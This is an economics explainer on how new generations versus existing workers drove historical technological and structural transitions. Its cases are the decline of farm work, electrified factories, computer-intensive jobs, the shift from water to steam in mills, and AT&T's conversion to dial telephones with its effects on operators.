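Both terms are zero at age 29.4 and close to zero at nearby ages, so any drop in farming among men of about that age counts as an effect of the date. If men of 50 leave farming more slowly over the same years, the difference counts as an effect of their age, not their generation.

The assumption could be wrong in either direction. If young men often help on the family farm before finding other work, some of the apparent effect of the date is due to ageing, and the true cohort share is higher. If many men come home at around 30 to take over their father's land, the true cohort share is lower. Porzio and colleagues tried several other ways of controlling for age and got similar results.

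| Countries | Yearly fall in farm share | Due to cohorts, ignoring age | Due to cohorts, controlling for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52 | 2.1% | 56% | 38% |
| 9 high-income | 3.4% | 59% | 59% |
| 24 middle-income | 2.2% | 56% | 27% |
| 19 low-income | 1.4% | 55% | 34% |

In rich countries, controlling for age makes no difference, which suggests that older farmers there were about as free to leave as young ones. In poorer countries, it makes a large difference. The researchers estimate that the cost of moving keeps the average man where he is from about age 49. Three countries with unusually large age effects pull down the middle-income figure.

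In their summary, Porzio and colleagues say that new cohorts drove "nearly half" of the global decline in farm work. The 56% figure is more useful for judging the speed of the change, because a farmer who stays when moving no longer pays still has to retire before the share of workers in farming falls, whatever his skills. The 38% is an estimate of how much of the decline came from younger men being better suited to other work.

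### What school had to do with it

Schooling is the obvious candidate for why younger men were different, since it is worth more in an office or a factory than in a field. In almost every country, cohorts with more schooling than the long-run trend predicted were less likely to farm. In cohorts with one extra year of schooling, the share who farmed was about 10% lower, for example 45% instead of 50%.

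That correlation could arise even if schooling had no effect. Parents who expect factories to open may keep their children in school, and those children would have taken the factory jobs even without the extra schooling. Porzio and colleagues therefore looked for events that changed schooling for other reasons.

Mozambique's war of independence from Portugal, fought between 1964 and 1975, disrupted the schools. Schooling had been rising, but children who reached school age during the war got no more education than those just before them. As adults, they were more likely to farm than expected from the trend. After independence, the new government expanded free education, and schooling rose faster and farm work fell faster among people born after 1970.

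The researchers collected 77 such political events and 33 reforms that extended compulsory schooling. Across all of them, when schooling sped up by a year relative to its earlier trend, the farm share fell by about 13.5%. Governments had carried out 13 of the 33 reforms only partly, slowly or in only some regions. After these weak reforms, schooling changed no more than it did at dates picked without regard to any reform. This is reassuring, because if governments passed such laws when farming was about to decline anyway, we would expect farm work to fall after the weak reforms too.

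Using only the properly implemented reforms, Porzio and colleagues estimated that a year of schooling cut the farm share by almost 17%. This estimate is shaky because the reforms predicted schooling only weakly in that analysis, with a test statistic below 3, where economists usually want at least 10.

The most convincing test comes from Indonesia, where the government built 61,000 primary schools between 1974 and 1978. Some districts got many more schools per child than others, and only children who were young enough could benefit. Porzio and colleagues followed a design by the economist Esther Duflo and compared boys who were 2 to 6 when the programme started with boys already 12 to 17, in districts with many new schools and in districts with few.

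Each extra school per 1,000 children added about 0.14 years of schooling. It lowered a boy's chance of growing up to work in farming by 0.9 percentage points and raised his chance of having another kind of job by 3.1 points. For a full year of schooling, the effects scale up to a 6.3-point drop in farm work and a 22.3-point rise in other work. Without the extra schooling, most of the additional workers outside farming would therefore have had no job, rather than a farm job.

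The farming estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from close to zero to about 12 points. The men who had benefited were only about 23 to 27 when they were surveyed in 1995. As with young people who hadn't yet got a driving licence, nobody could be sure they would behave the same way at 40.

Still, the estimates from these sources agree in direction and are large enough to matter. Average schooling rose by about a tenth of a year with each new birth cohort. If a year of schooling cuts the farm share by 10%, the rise in schooling would reduce farm work by a little over 1% a year, or half the actual decline.

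### Why higher farm pay halves the effect

That calculation assumes that farm wages and food prices stay the same when educated young people turn down farm work, but both tend to rise. Each remaining farmer has more land to work, so an extra worker is worth more. Food prices may also rise because fewer people are growing food, which makes farming more attractive. As a result, some men who would have left stay.

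Porzio and colleagues estimated the size of this response in two ways, with a model of the economy and by comparing countries where the cohorts changed quickly with countries where they changed slowly. Both suggested that for every 100 men whose education takes them off the land, higher farm pay keeps roughly 50 others on it. Better-educated cohorts would therefore account for about 20% of the observed decline in farm work, rather than 40%.

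The 20% is an estimate of how much of the decline would not have happened if younger cohorts had been no better educated than their elders. It does not mean that turnover accounted for only 20% of the change, because without the extra education, farm pay would have been lower and more older farmers would have left. Turnover and switching are therefore partly substitutes, since young people who avoid farming make it easier for older farmers to stay.

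Schooling was also partly a response to the decline of farming. From the 1960s, the Green Revolution brought high-yielding varieties of wheat, rice and maize, which let fewer farmers grow more food. In countries that specialised in these crops, farm employment fell faster and children stayed in school longer. Porzio and colleagues estimate that such responses account for about half of the growth in workers' skills. The rest had other causes, such as cheaper schooling or new laws, so education independently explains less than the full 20%.

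More schooling also doesn't create the jobs that educated people hope to get. Porzio and Rossi warned in VoxDev's *Human capital growth* (2022) that young people may end up frustrated, with skills they can't use, if there aren't enough suitable jobs when they leave school.

### A second count, with women included

Vindas Quesada (2019) made a similar count with the economists Bart Hobijn and Todd Schoellman in *Essays on Economic Growth and Structural Transformation*. They used American censuses from 1870 to 2010 and surveys from 59 other countries, and included working women as well as men. The table shows the share of the change in employment that came from new cohorts replacing old ones.

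| | All three sectors | Agriculture | Manufacturing | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 53% | 71% | 36% | 41% |
| Other countries | 53% | 66% | 23% | 48% |

Generational turnover accounted for most of the change in agricultural employment but much less of the change in manufacturing, where people more often moved in or out during their careers. The figures for agriculture are higher than the 56% for men alone. This may be partly because American censuses are usually ten years apart, and longer gaps raise the share of change attributed to turnover. Women's choices may also have contributed. Rossi and Porzio (2025), in *Unpacking economic development*, have since assembled cohort data that include labour force participation by gender, which should make it easier to find out whether they did.

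Even the people who switched were mostly young. *Structural Transformation by Cohort* (Schoellman and Hobijn, 2017), an earlier version of the work, found that half of the movement within cohorts had happened by age 30 and most of it by 40. But the later version attributes this mainly to young workers outnumbering old ones. The average worker's tendency to change sector fell until age 40 or 50 and then rose again. Some of that late movement may be retirement, since the share of a cohort's workers who farm rises if its factory workers retire earlier than its farmers.

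Vindas Quesada and his co-authors also found evidence against schooling as the main explanation. They sorted American workers into 16 groups by sex, marital status and four levels of education. Shifts in the relative sizes of these groups accounted for 16% of the change across all sectors and only 10% in agriculture. If farming had declined mainly because people became more educated, the figure should have been much larger.

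Measuring schooling in four levels misses an extra year or two within the same level, as well as better teaching. But Porzio and colleagues found that schooling had, if anything, a larger effect in rich countries, so the American result is hard to dismiss as a special case.

Vindas Quesada and his co-authors suggest instead that newcomers matter because they haven't yet committed to a trade. In their model, anyone who changes sector has to spend time retraining, and the model fits the data only if this takes longer for older workers. A school leaver has to train for something anyway, so he may as well choose an industry that is growing. On this view, a 20-year-old has an advantage over his father even if they had the same education.

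The age controls that Porzio and colleagues use may not fully separate this advantage from skill. They account for how much harder it is for a 50-year-old to move than for a 29-year-old. But if a 29-year-old already finds it hard to leave his first trade, and a school leaver has no trade to leave, part of the difference between generations will still look like a difference in skill.

The two explanations imply different speeds. If education drives the decline, farming can shrink only as fast as schools turn out better-educated cohorts. If newcomers are simply free to choose, a single cohort can enter other industries as soon as its members see where wages are heading. In the model, retraining costs even speed up the decline of farming. Young people who know that switching later will be expensive choose a growing industry from the start, and this more than offsets the older workers who stay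 in farming.

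## Electrified factories and computer-intensive jobs

How long it takes to retrain depends on what a worker already knows. A farm labourer who took a factory job in 1910 went from one kind of manual work to another. A factory worker who lost his job in 1985 and wanted to become an engineer faced years of study. Experienced workers may therefore move quickly into the new jobs that some technologies create, while other technologies create jobs that can't be filled until the next generation has trained for them.

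In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (2024), Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar looked for this difference in American history by comparing the decades after 1900, when electricity and assembly lines transformed manufacturing, with the decades after 1980, when information and communications technology (ICT) spread through the economy. Older workers moved into the growing jobs in the first period but hardly at all in the second.

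### Which jobs the technology favoured

The researchers used census data on men aged 16 to 64, sorted into 201 occupations for 1900–1940 and 310 for 1980–2019. They assumed that a technology raises demand for an occupation if many of its workers are in industries that use the technology heavily:

exposure = sum over all industries of (share of the occupation's workers in the industry) × (importance of the technology there)

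For the early period, importance is 1 in manufacturing and 0 everywhere else. If 80% of the men in an occupation worked in manufacturing in 1900, its exposure was 0.8. For the later period, importance is ICT's share of an industry's costs in 1997. The researchers then converted both measures into standard deviations, so one unit is a typical difference between occupations.

The most exposed occupations in 1900 included millwrights, typesetters and toolmakers, as we might expect. The later list is odder, with secondary school teachers first and clergy and hairdressers in the top ten. The measure depends on what an industry buys, including telephone services, broadcasting and films, not on whether its workers use computers, so "computer-intensive" is a loose label for these jobs. But Adão and colleagues got similar results for employment when they ranked occupations by how much cognitive work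 they involve, which puts engineers and chemists at the top.

They then estimated this equation for each later census:

log(employment in year t) − log(employment at the start) = β × exposure + constant + error

Here β measures how much faster employment grew in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed. Larger occupations count for more in the estimate. The table converts the results into percentages.

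| Extra growth in exposed jobs | Factory, 1900–1920 | Factory, 1900–1940 | Computer-intensive, 1980–2000 | Computer-intensive, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 17% | 21% | 4% | 10% |
| Aged 16–29 | 18% | 23% | 5% | 15% |
| Aged 30–64 | 13% | 18% | 2% | 6% |

The article's text gives the effects over the full periods as 0.2% and 0.1%, but its tables report log changes of 0.190 and 0.099, which are rises of about 21% and 10%.

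Most of the growth in factory jobs had happened by 1920. For computer-intensive jobs, none of the estimates for the first 20 years differs statistically from zero. Over the full periods, younger men's response, measured in logs, was 21% larger than older men's in the factory era and 124% larger in the computer era.

Adão and colleagues say that younger generations drove the entire computer transition, which slightly overstates their results. Their best estimate for older men is a 6% rise, though the true figure could easily be zero. The 124% gap is statistically significant and the 21% gap isn't, but going by the published margins of error, the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

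The older group included different people at the start and end of the period, as in the data on internet use among people over 65. Nobody aged 30 to 64 in 2019 had been over 25 in 1980, so we can learn little from the 40-year figures about whether the older workers of 1980 changed jobs. The 20-year figures are more useful because most men aged 30 to 64 in 2000 had already been of working age in 1980. Over 20 years, older men's employment grew by an extra 13% in factory jobs and 2% in computer-intensive jobs, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

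The growth among younger men by 2019 must be turnover, because nobody who was under 30 then had been born by 1980.

### Pay rose first

Pay in computer-intensive jobs rose relative to other jobs during the 1980s, but employment in them didn't. Employment began to catch up only after 2000, as the pay advantage faded. This suggests that employers wanted more people for these jobs almost immediately and spent years competing for those who could already do them.

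The timing counts against a simpler explanation, that computers were slow to improve or become useful. If that were the reason, employers would have wanted more workers only gradually, and pay would have risen gradually too.

It is clearer that the pay advantage appeared than that it later faded. When the researchers ranked jobs by cognitive work instead, relative pay kept rising until about 2010. The evidence on pay for the early period is even thinner, because the census didn't ask about income before 1940. Other historical statistics show that manufacturing pay rose little relative to other non-farm pay between 1900 and the mid-1920s. If those figures are right, enough workers moved into factories to meet the demand without much of a relative raise.

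### How far apart two jobs are

Skill specificity would explain these patterns if existing workers' skills suited factory jobs better than computer-intensive ones. To measure this, Adão and colleagues compared the tasks that each job involves, using ratings from a government dictionary of occupations published in 1977. The task distance from job A to job B is

distance = sum of a × log(a/b) over manual, routine and cognitive tasks

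where a and b are the shares of each kind of task in the two jobs. Two jobs with the same mix are at distance zero. These three invented jobs show how it works.

| | Manual | Routine | Cognitive | Distance from farm labourer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm labourer | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Machine operator | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Engineer | 10% | 20% | 70% | 1.00 |

Distance is a reasonable guide to how easily people can move, since other economists have found that workers change jobs more often between occupations with similar tasks.

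In 1900 nearly 40% of the men in the sample were farmers or farm labourers, and another 13% were general labourers. The jobs that manufacturing favoured were no further from other jobs than average. In 1980, by contrast, the more computer-intensive a job was, the further it tended to be from other jobs.

Distance also helps explain which computer-intensive jobs grew. Among jobs at an average distance from others, one standard deviation more exposure raised employment by about 13% by 2019. Among jobs one standard deviation more distant, it raised employment by only about 5%, but relative pay increased more. We would expect this if employers couldn't find enough people with the right skills, though the estimates are rather imprecise.

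The measure is crude. The researchers had no comparable ratings for 1900, so they used those from 1977 and assumed that the ranking of jobs had changed little. They also divided all work into only three kinds, so a chemist and a schoolteacher may both do mostly cognitive work even though neither could quickly take over the other's job.

### Why weak movement by older workers slows the whole change

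Adão and colleagues built a model to work out how skill specificity affects the speed of a transition. It has two kinds of work, and an invention permanently makes one of them more productive. The labour that each generation supplies to the improved work depends on pay in two ways:

extra labour = η × (pay premium now) + ψ × (lifetime pay gain at entry)

The pay premium is how much pay for the improved work rises relative to pay for the other kind. The lifetime pay gain is the sum of the premiums a new worker can expect in all future years, discounted by 2% a year.

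The number η (eta) measures how readily people change jobs with the skills they already have, and it is small when skill specificity is strong. The number ψ (psi) measures how readily new workers choose different skills when they expect those skills to pay. People who were already working when the invention arrived had already chosen their skills, so only η applies to them.

When the invention arrives, employers want more people for the work it improves, so pay for that work rises. If existing workers can move into it easily, they take many of the jobs, which limits the rise. If they can't, pay rises further, so young people starting work expect a larger gain over their careers and more of them train for the improved work. As they replace retiring workers, employment in it grows and the pay premium shrinks.

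When few existing workers move, the transition is therefore slower in the short run, but entrants also have a stronger reason to behave differently from older workers. The second effect disappears if pay is fixed, because entrants then expect the same lifetime gain however few older workers move.

The model's formulas and settings give the following results for a 30% rise in demand.

| | Existing workers can't move (η = 0) | They move fairly easily (η = 3) |
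|---|---|---|
| Initial rise in relative pay | about 10% | about 5% |
| Share of the long-run rise in employment, immediately | 0% | 57% |
| After 10 years | 50% | 74% |
| After 20 years | 75% | 85% |

In the first column, entrants do all the adjusting, yet half of the adjustment is complete within ten years, when only about a quarter of the workforce has turned over. It happens faster than turnover because the first entrants crowd into the improved work while its pay is highest. A transition that depends on new generations can therefore be faster than their share of the workforce suggests, if they respond strongly enough to pay.

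Entrants in the model probably respond too strongly to pay. The model is set so that a permanent 1% rise in relative pay leads new generations to supply 20% more labour to the improved work, relative to the other kind. That setting comes from an experiment on American students' choice of degree subject, in which a 1% rise in expected relative earnings raised the odds of choosing a subject by about 0.4%. If entrants in the model responded that weakly, half of the adjustment would take about 24 years instead of ten, and the total adjustment would be much smaller.

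The article also overstates how much of the change existing workers miss. Adão and colleagues say that workers present at the start could expect to miss half of it. By their own formulas, the rise in employment in the improved work would average 29% less than its long-run size over those workers' remaining careers. They get one half by dividing the shortfall by the productivity gain rather than by the rise in employment.

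The model reproduces the rise and fall of pay in computer-intensive jobs and the late growth in employment. Its match with older workers' behaviour is less impressive, because the researchers chose η to produce it. They set η to zero for the computer era, when older men barely responded, and made it extremely large for the factory era. They acknowledge that they can't say how much of this difference is due to task distance.

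The model's age groups don't quite match the census's either. In the model, people count as young for 29 years after choosing their skills, but a man who started work at 18 left the census's younger group after 12 years. Many of the men who entered computer-intensive jobs in the 1990s and 2000s were therefore in the older group by 2019, which should have raised the older group's figures.

### Using a computer and getting a computer-intensive job

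Evidence from Germany suggests that reluctance to use computers did not keep older workers out of computer-intensive jobs. Adão and colleagues used a 2012 survey of working conditions to compare how many people under and over 40 relied heavily on computers and the internet at work. Use was much higher in occupations with more cognitive work, but older and younger workers reported similar use of both when their occupations involved similar amounts of cognitive work.

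The older workers in that survey were all at least 18, or very nearly, when the World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991, so those who used it at work had taken it up as adults. For many of them, this may have been supplier-led switching, with employers putting a computer on every desk. The tools spread because existing workers learned to use them, but the jobs that benefited most grew mainly because young people entered them.

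A bookkeeper who switches from a paper ledger to a spreadsheet is still a bookkeeper. She already knows what the numbers mean and only has to learn a new way to record them. To become a software engineer, she would have to give up most of the knowledge that makes her valuable and compete with graduates who have spent years learning the work.

The German survey has limits. It covers only people who still had jobs in these occupations, so it would miss older workers who had left because they couldn't or wouldn't use computers. It also took place about 30 years after personal computers appeared, so it could miss a slow start by older workers who had since caught up. And two heavy computer users may do very different things with their computers.

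Other German evidence supports the idea that young people trained for the new jobs. *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2020) reports that the number of trainees grew faster in occupations with more cognitive work. It also compares regions that got broadband internet early with regions where older features of the telephone network delayed it. Where broadband arrived early, employment shifted towards cognitive jobs from 2005. The shift was clear among younger workers but too small to detect among older ones.

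This is stronger evidence that a computer technology caused the difference between generations than the American comparison is, because the regions shared a national economy but got broadband at different times. But it covers only the first years after broadband arrived, when we would expect few people in mid-career to retrain.

Managerial, professional and technical jobs also became more common among older men in most of the 17 developed countries covered by the 2024 article, whose figures are mostly for 1997 to 2017. The shift towards these jobs was 73% faster among men under 40. Turnover therefore contributed more than its share, but existing workers may have accounted for part of the growth.

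### Could something else explain the difference?

Changing jobs may simply have been easier a century ago, whatever the new job involved. Adão and colleagues think this is unlikely but don't rule it out. Taking a factory job often meant moving from the countryside to a city, and a family had less to fall back on while its main earner looked for work. Suitable vacancies were also probably harder to find. But company pensions and pay that rises with long service were less common in 1900, so older men may have had less to lose by leaving an employer.

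It is hard to believe that computers also made young workers much more productive than older ones with the same skills. If they had, employers would have had a reason to prefer young people, and we would expect young workers' pay to have risen faster within computer-intensive jobs. But by 2019, exposure had affected both groups' pay almost equally, and when the researchers ranked jobs by cognitive work, older men's pay had risen more. The similar computer use in Germany is further evidence against a strong bias towards youth.

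Cheaper schooling in the early 20th century can't explain why older men also moved into factory work. It could have made it easier for young people to prepare for that work, but this would have widened the gap between young and old. Shorter working lives can't explain it either, because the workforce would have turned over faster without anyone in it becoming more willing to change jobs.

Adão and colleagues also checked whether immigration or changes in the jobs open to minorities could explain their results. Their estimates hardly changed when they included only men born in the United States or only white men.

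The figures cover only men, but women moved into professional and managerial work in large numbers after 1980. If women in their thirties and forties entered computer-intensive jobs after years in other work or at home, the figures would understate how much of the growth in those jobs came from people who were already adults.

Electricity may not have caused the early growth in factory jobs. The main measure counts every manufacturing industry equally, so it also picks up anything else that raised demand for factory workers, such as war. The researchers got similar results with a measure of electricity use, but that measure relies on 1947 data and puts all industries outside manufacturing in one group, so it still mostly compares factories with everything else. The contrast between the two eras is useful evidence about how readily older workers can move, even if it doesn't isolate the effect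 of electricity.

### Replacing the factory instead of the worker

Workers moved into factory jobs quickly, but the factories took decades to make good use of electricity. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He wanted to explain why productivity grew slowly in the 1980s even though computers seemed to be everywhere, and he argued that the electric motor had gone through a similar phase.

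A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines, so the layout had to follow the shafts. Factory owners could replace the steam engine with an electric motor and change nothing else, but as the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains, that didn't bring the main benefits. These came from giving each machine its own motor, a change that Devine (1983) traces from 1880 to 1930.

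With separate motors, managers could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how this reduced handling and allowed lighter, single-storey buildings, since the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. Managers could also rearrange one department without stopping the whole factory.

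To get all of this, a company usually needed a new building. If its old factory still worked, the savings often didn't justify tearing it down, so many owners compromised by using one motor to drive a short shaft for a group of machines. These owners had started using electricity but had barely reorganised the work.

Electric motors supplied just over half of the power in American factories in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Cheaper electricity from large power stations and heavy investment in new plant during the 1920s contributed to this shift. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to both labour and capital, grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year.

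David and Wright credit changes in the labor market, as well as electricity, for this surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the early 1920s hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. The surge was also unusually broad. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which fits a cause that affected nearly all factories.

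The delay came from the time it took to replace old factories rather than workers. A 50-year-old machinist could leave a factory full of belts and shafts and start work in an electrified one the next week. Most of the relative growth in factory jobs happened before 1920, while most of the gain in productivity came afterwards, so the workforce shifted well before owners had finished rebuilding.

*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) extends the argument to other things that have to change along with a major technology, including skills, company organisation and regulation. David expected these changes to take decades, even when the technology itself was improving quickly. His comparison helps explain the delay, but it can't be used as a timetable for another technology, because a software company doesn't need a new building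 and some offices can reorganise without replacing their equipment.

Records of individual factories would show how much of a change came from new plants and how much from old plants that converted. Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues assembled such records for an earlier change, from water to steam power, in *Gaining Steam* (2025). They used about 80,000 census entries for American flour and lumber mills between 1850 and 1880, and matched entries by hand to follow the same mills from one decade to the next.

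New mills were about four times as likely to use steam as existing water-powered mills were to switch to it. At first, 29% of new mills used steam, and 8% of surviving water mills switched to it. By the end of the period, those shares had risen to about 47% and 12%. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that switching cost a mill about two months' revenue, mostly because its owner had to abandon dams and other waterworks that nobody else would buy.

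Many owners of new mills also chose water over steam. Just 2% of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850, so steam should have taken over almost completely if old mills had been the only obstacle. Steam engines had high fixed costs, which made them a poor choice for small mills. Some of these mills later grew large enough to benefit from steam, but by then their owners had invested in waterworks and were reluctant to abandon them.

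Hornbeck and colleagues describe this as recurring lock-in. Rapid turnover spreads a technology only if entrants choose it, and more than half of new mills still chose water power at the end of the period. In their simulations, steam spreads quickly, even with the same switching costs, if it is cheap to install and so suits small mills from the start.

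## Dial telephones: when the company switches everyone

Unlike mill owners, who could decide whether to change from water to steam, telephone subscribers had no say in whether an operator or a machine connected their calls. In 1910 an American making a call usually picked up the receiver and told an operator whom she wanted to reach, and the operator plugged a wire into a switchboard to complete the circuit. With mechanical switching, the caller turned a dial on her telephone, and equipment at the local exchange made the connection.

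Dial telephones are a very clear case of supplier-led switching. When the telephone company converted a town to dial service, all the subscribers there started dialling at once, whether they were 20 or 80. The economists Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) report in *Answering the Call of Automation* that the company usually spent two or three years preparing an exchange, but the changeover took only a few minutes. Cities with fewer than 100,000 people typically converted all at once, while larger ones converted one exchange at a time.

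The company was usually a subsidiary of AT&T, which served almost 80% of the country's telephones by the early 1930s. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). Dial telephones made up 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The conversion programme ended in 1978 on Santa Catalina Island, off California.

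In a town that converted in one night, dial use went from zero to 100%, and switching supplied all 100 points.

Nationally, about 5% of the remaining manual telephones changed to dial each year in the 1930s. This rate doesn't show that Americans were reluctant to dial, because the telephone company decided when to switch each subscriber and did it overnight. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, converted more than 14 years later, in March 1939.

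AT&T's conversion to dial telephones followed an S-shaped curve, like the adoption of hybrid corn, but the curve shows the order in which managers converted their exchanges. It flattened during the Depression, when managers planned few conversions, and again during the Second World War, when the government restricted the use of copper.

### Why one company took so long

Almon Strowger invented mechanical switching in 1889. AT&T began testing automatic equipment in the early 1900s, but for years the machines couldn't match operators on speed or accuracy, and its engineers didn't recommend them for large cities until 1917. Part of the delay was therefore due to the technology.

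Another part came from AT&T's dependence on operators. Connecting a call was a single, well-defined task, but the company had built almost everything else around the women who did it.

| Part of the business | What AT&T had to change |
|---|---|
| Telephone sets | Give every subscriber a telephone with a dial |
| Numbers | Replace a system in which callers told the operator the name of an exchange and four digits |
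| Directories | Print new ones with the new numbers |
| Billing | Find other ways to time calls and record charges |
| Information and emergency calls | Set up new ways to handle them |
| Staff | Hire temporary operators before the conversion and maintenance workers after it |
| Prices | Get regulators to approve new rates |

Callers knew exchanges by name, but a dial had only ten numbers. This problem could have stopped the switch to dial telephones. AT&T solved it by printing letters next to the numbers, so that callers could dial the start of an exchange's name.

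Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can hold up automation. Each activity in the firm, such as billing, combines a task of its own with one that all the activities share, which here is connecting calls. The cost of one activity is

cost = 1 − (α/2) × (number of its two tasks that machines do) − β if both tasks are done the same way

Suppose the saving from mechanising both tasks, α, is 0.2, and the benefit of having them fit together, β, is 0.15.

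| | Cost of each activity |
|---|---|
| People do both tasks | 0.85 |
| A machine connects calls and people do the rest | 0.90 |
| Machines do both tasks | 0.65 |

Mechanising only the switchboard raises the firm's total costs, even though the machine is cheaper than the operators. This happens whenever β is more than half of α. Mechanising everything would cut costs by almost a quarter, but the firm would have to pay to convert every activity, and the conversion may cost more than it saves.

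These values are invented, and Feigenbaum and Gross didn't estimate the real ones, so we can't use the model to work out how many years of delay the connections caused. Census records suggest that AT&T reorganised its work when a city converted. The local telephone industry employed about 14% more electrical engineers, 9% more managers and 10% fewer electricians. Employers who deploy AI agents may face a similar problem if the task they automate is tied to many others.

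By the 1920s AT&T knew how to convert an exchange, but it took another half-century to convert them all. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this mainly to the small size of the remaining exchanges. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and over a billion for 45,000. Manual switching therefore became much harder as a city grew, and machines saved far more in large cities than in small ones. By 1940 AT&T and other companies had at least partly converted 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study, 31% of those ranked 101st to 500th, and 7% of the smaller ones. Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when its exchange was converted.

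AT&T had a reason to buy the machines even though it was a monopoly, because regulators let it charge more when it invested in equipment. State-run telephone services elsewhere were just as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's switch took from 1912 to 1991.

### Subscribers who didn't want to dial

Some people objected to dialling their own calls. In May 1930 the US Senate ordered the removal of its new dial telephones, after members complained that the telephone company had made them do an operator's job. Some of the younger senators preferred the dial, and the company eventually supplied telephones that let users either dial or go through an operator.

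Few subscribers had that much influence. AT&T used newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations to teach them to dial, and some who disliked dialing may have hired secretaries to place their calls. A 1930 opinion poll might well have found an age gap like the one in the Senate, but it would not have helped predict when any given town would switch to dial.

Subscribers' habits mattered so little partly because dialling was easy to learn, and partly because AT&T was usually the only telephone company in a city. A search engine can switch its users in the same way by putting AI summaries above its results, but they can ignore the summaries or use another search engine. Suppliers are also better at getting people to start using a technology than at getting them to use it more, as AT&T could make everyone dial but couldn't make them call more often.

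### What happened to the operators

The conversions affected the women at the switchboards much more than the people making calls. In 1920 telephone operators were about 2% of all working women in the United States and 4% of young, white, American-born working women. AT&T hired mainly from this second group and employed no Black operators until after 1940.

To find out what happened to operators, Feigenbaum and Gross first worked out when each city switched to dial, by searching more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports and adding AT&T's records. Then they had to find the same women in two censuses ten years apart, which was difficult because most women changed their surname when they married. They used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people link their ancestors to old records, and followed more than 27,000 operators from 1920 to 1930 or from 1930 to 1940.

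They compared operators in cities that converted during the decade with operators in cities that didn't. They also compared each operator with similar working women from her neighbourhood, to account for other changes in the city. The table gives the estimated effects of conversion ten years after the first census, in percentage points.

| Age at first census | Still an operator in the telephone industry | Working at all | In a lower-paying occupation, if working |
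|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | −8 | −4 | +10 |
| 16–20 | −5 | −3 | +6 |
| 21–25 | −8 | −3 | +19 |
| 26 and over | −12 | −7 | +6 |

Women over 25 were the most likely to drop out of work, and they were the only age group whose employment clearly fell by more than chance would explain. Former operators who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the occupations of former operators in cities without a conversion.

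Dial machines replaced most local operators, but most operators would have left within ten years anyway. Only about a quarter of those in unconverted cities were still in the job by then, so an 8-point drop means the conversion removed about a third of those who would have stayed. The averages also include women who had already quit when the machines arrived, so women still at the switchboard on the last day probably lost more than these figures suggest. A census every ten years would also miss any months they spent unemployed in between.

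Few displaced operators found other work with the telephone company. Conversion raised an operator's chance of having a different job in the telephone industry by only about one percentage point, and it hardly changed her chance of operating a switchboard for another kind of employer. The Women's Bureau, a government agency, surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, which leaves 27 without a job.

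*Adjusting to Automation*, Feigenbaum's Broadstreet blog post about the research, cites a cheerful 1925 *Indianapolis Star* article, "Cupid Beats Out Old Man Hunger", which reported that 25 of the city's 250 displaced operators would soon marry. In the census data, however, conversion to dial had no clear effect on marriage among younger operators and at most a modest effect among those over 25.

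### The women who came later

Young women who entered the labour market after a conversion found far fewer jobs at the switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the number of young, white, American-born operators fell by 50 to 80% at once and didn't recover. Their study of AT&T's organisation, which used a slightly different method, implies a smaller drop of about 41% among women aged 16 to 25, compared with 28% among older operators. Companies still needed operators for long-distance calls and enquiries, and they preferred experienced women for this more complex work.

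Yet young women in the converted cities were as likely to have a job as before. About 40% of those aged 16 to 25 were working, and the estimated effect of conversion on that figure was 0.03 percentage points. But only 0.7% of this group had held the lost operator jobs, and the margin of error was about 0.8 points either way, so the employment rate alone can't show that any of those jobs were replaced.

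The jobs young women took instead are more informative. Among those who worked, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share who were typists or secretaries by 0.5. Other shares have to rise when one falls, but if would-be operators had spread out in proportion to the jobs young women already held, restaurant work would have gained less than 0.1 points and secretarial work about 0.2. Much of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before, which suggests that some employers created new jobs for women the telephone company no longer hired.

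Some of these newcomers were still worse off. Women in their early twenties often found office work that paid about as well as switchboard work, but teenagers more often became waitresses. Conversion shifted 16- to 20-year-olds into occupations that paid about 2% less on average. In cities where the Depression was most severe, employment among young women did fall after a conversion, because entrants could adapt easily only when other employers were hiring.

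The timing of conversions probably doesn't explain these results. If companies had installed the machines mainly where workers were scarce, displaced women would have found jobs unusually easily. But the main predictor of conversion was a city's population, and young women's employment had been following similar trends in cities about to convert and in other cities.

High staff turnover made it easier for the labour market to adjust through new entrants. Up to 40% of operators left each year. At that rate, a company that stopped replacing them could in principle have lost 64% of its operators in two years and 78% in three. Preparing an exchange for dial service took about as long, and AT&T's engineers expected the machines to cut the number of operators by 70 to 80%. But long-serving operators were probably less likely to leave, and they had the most to lose when the switchboard closed.

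Having specialized skills also hurt them, as it did older men in the computer era, because few other employers wanted switchboard experience.

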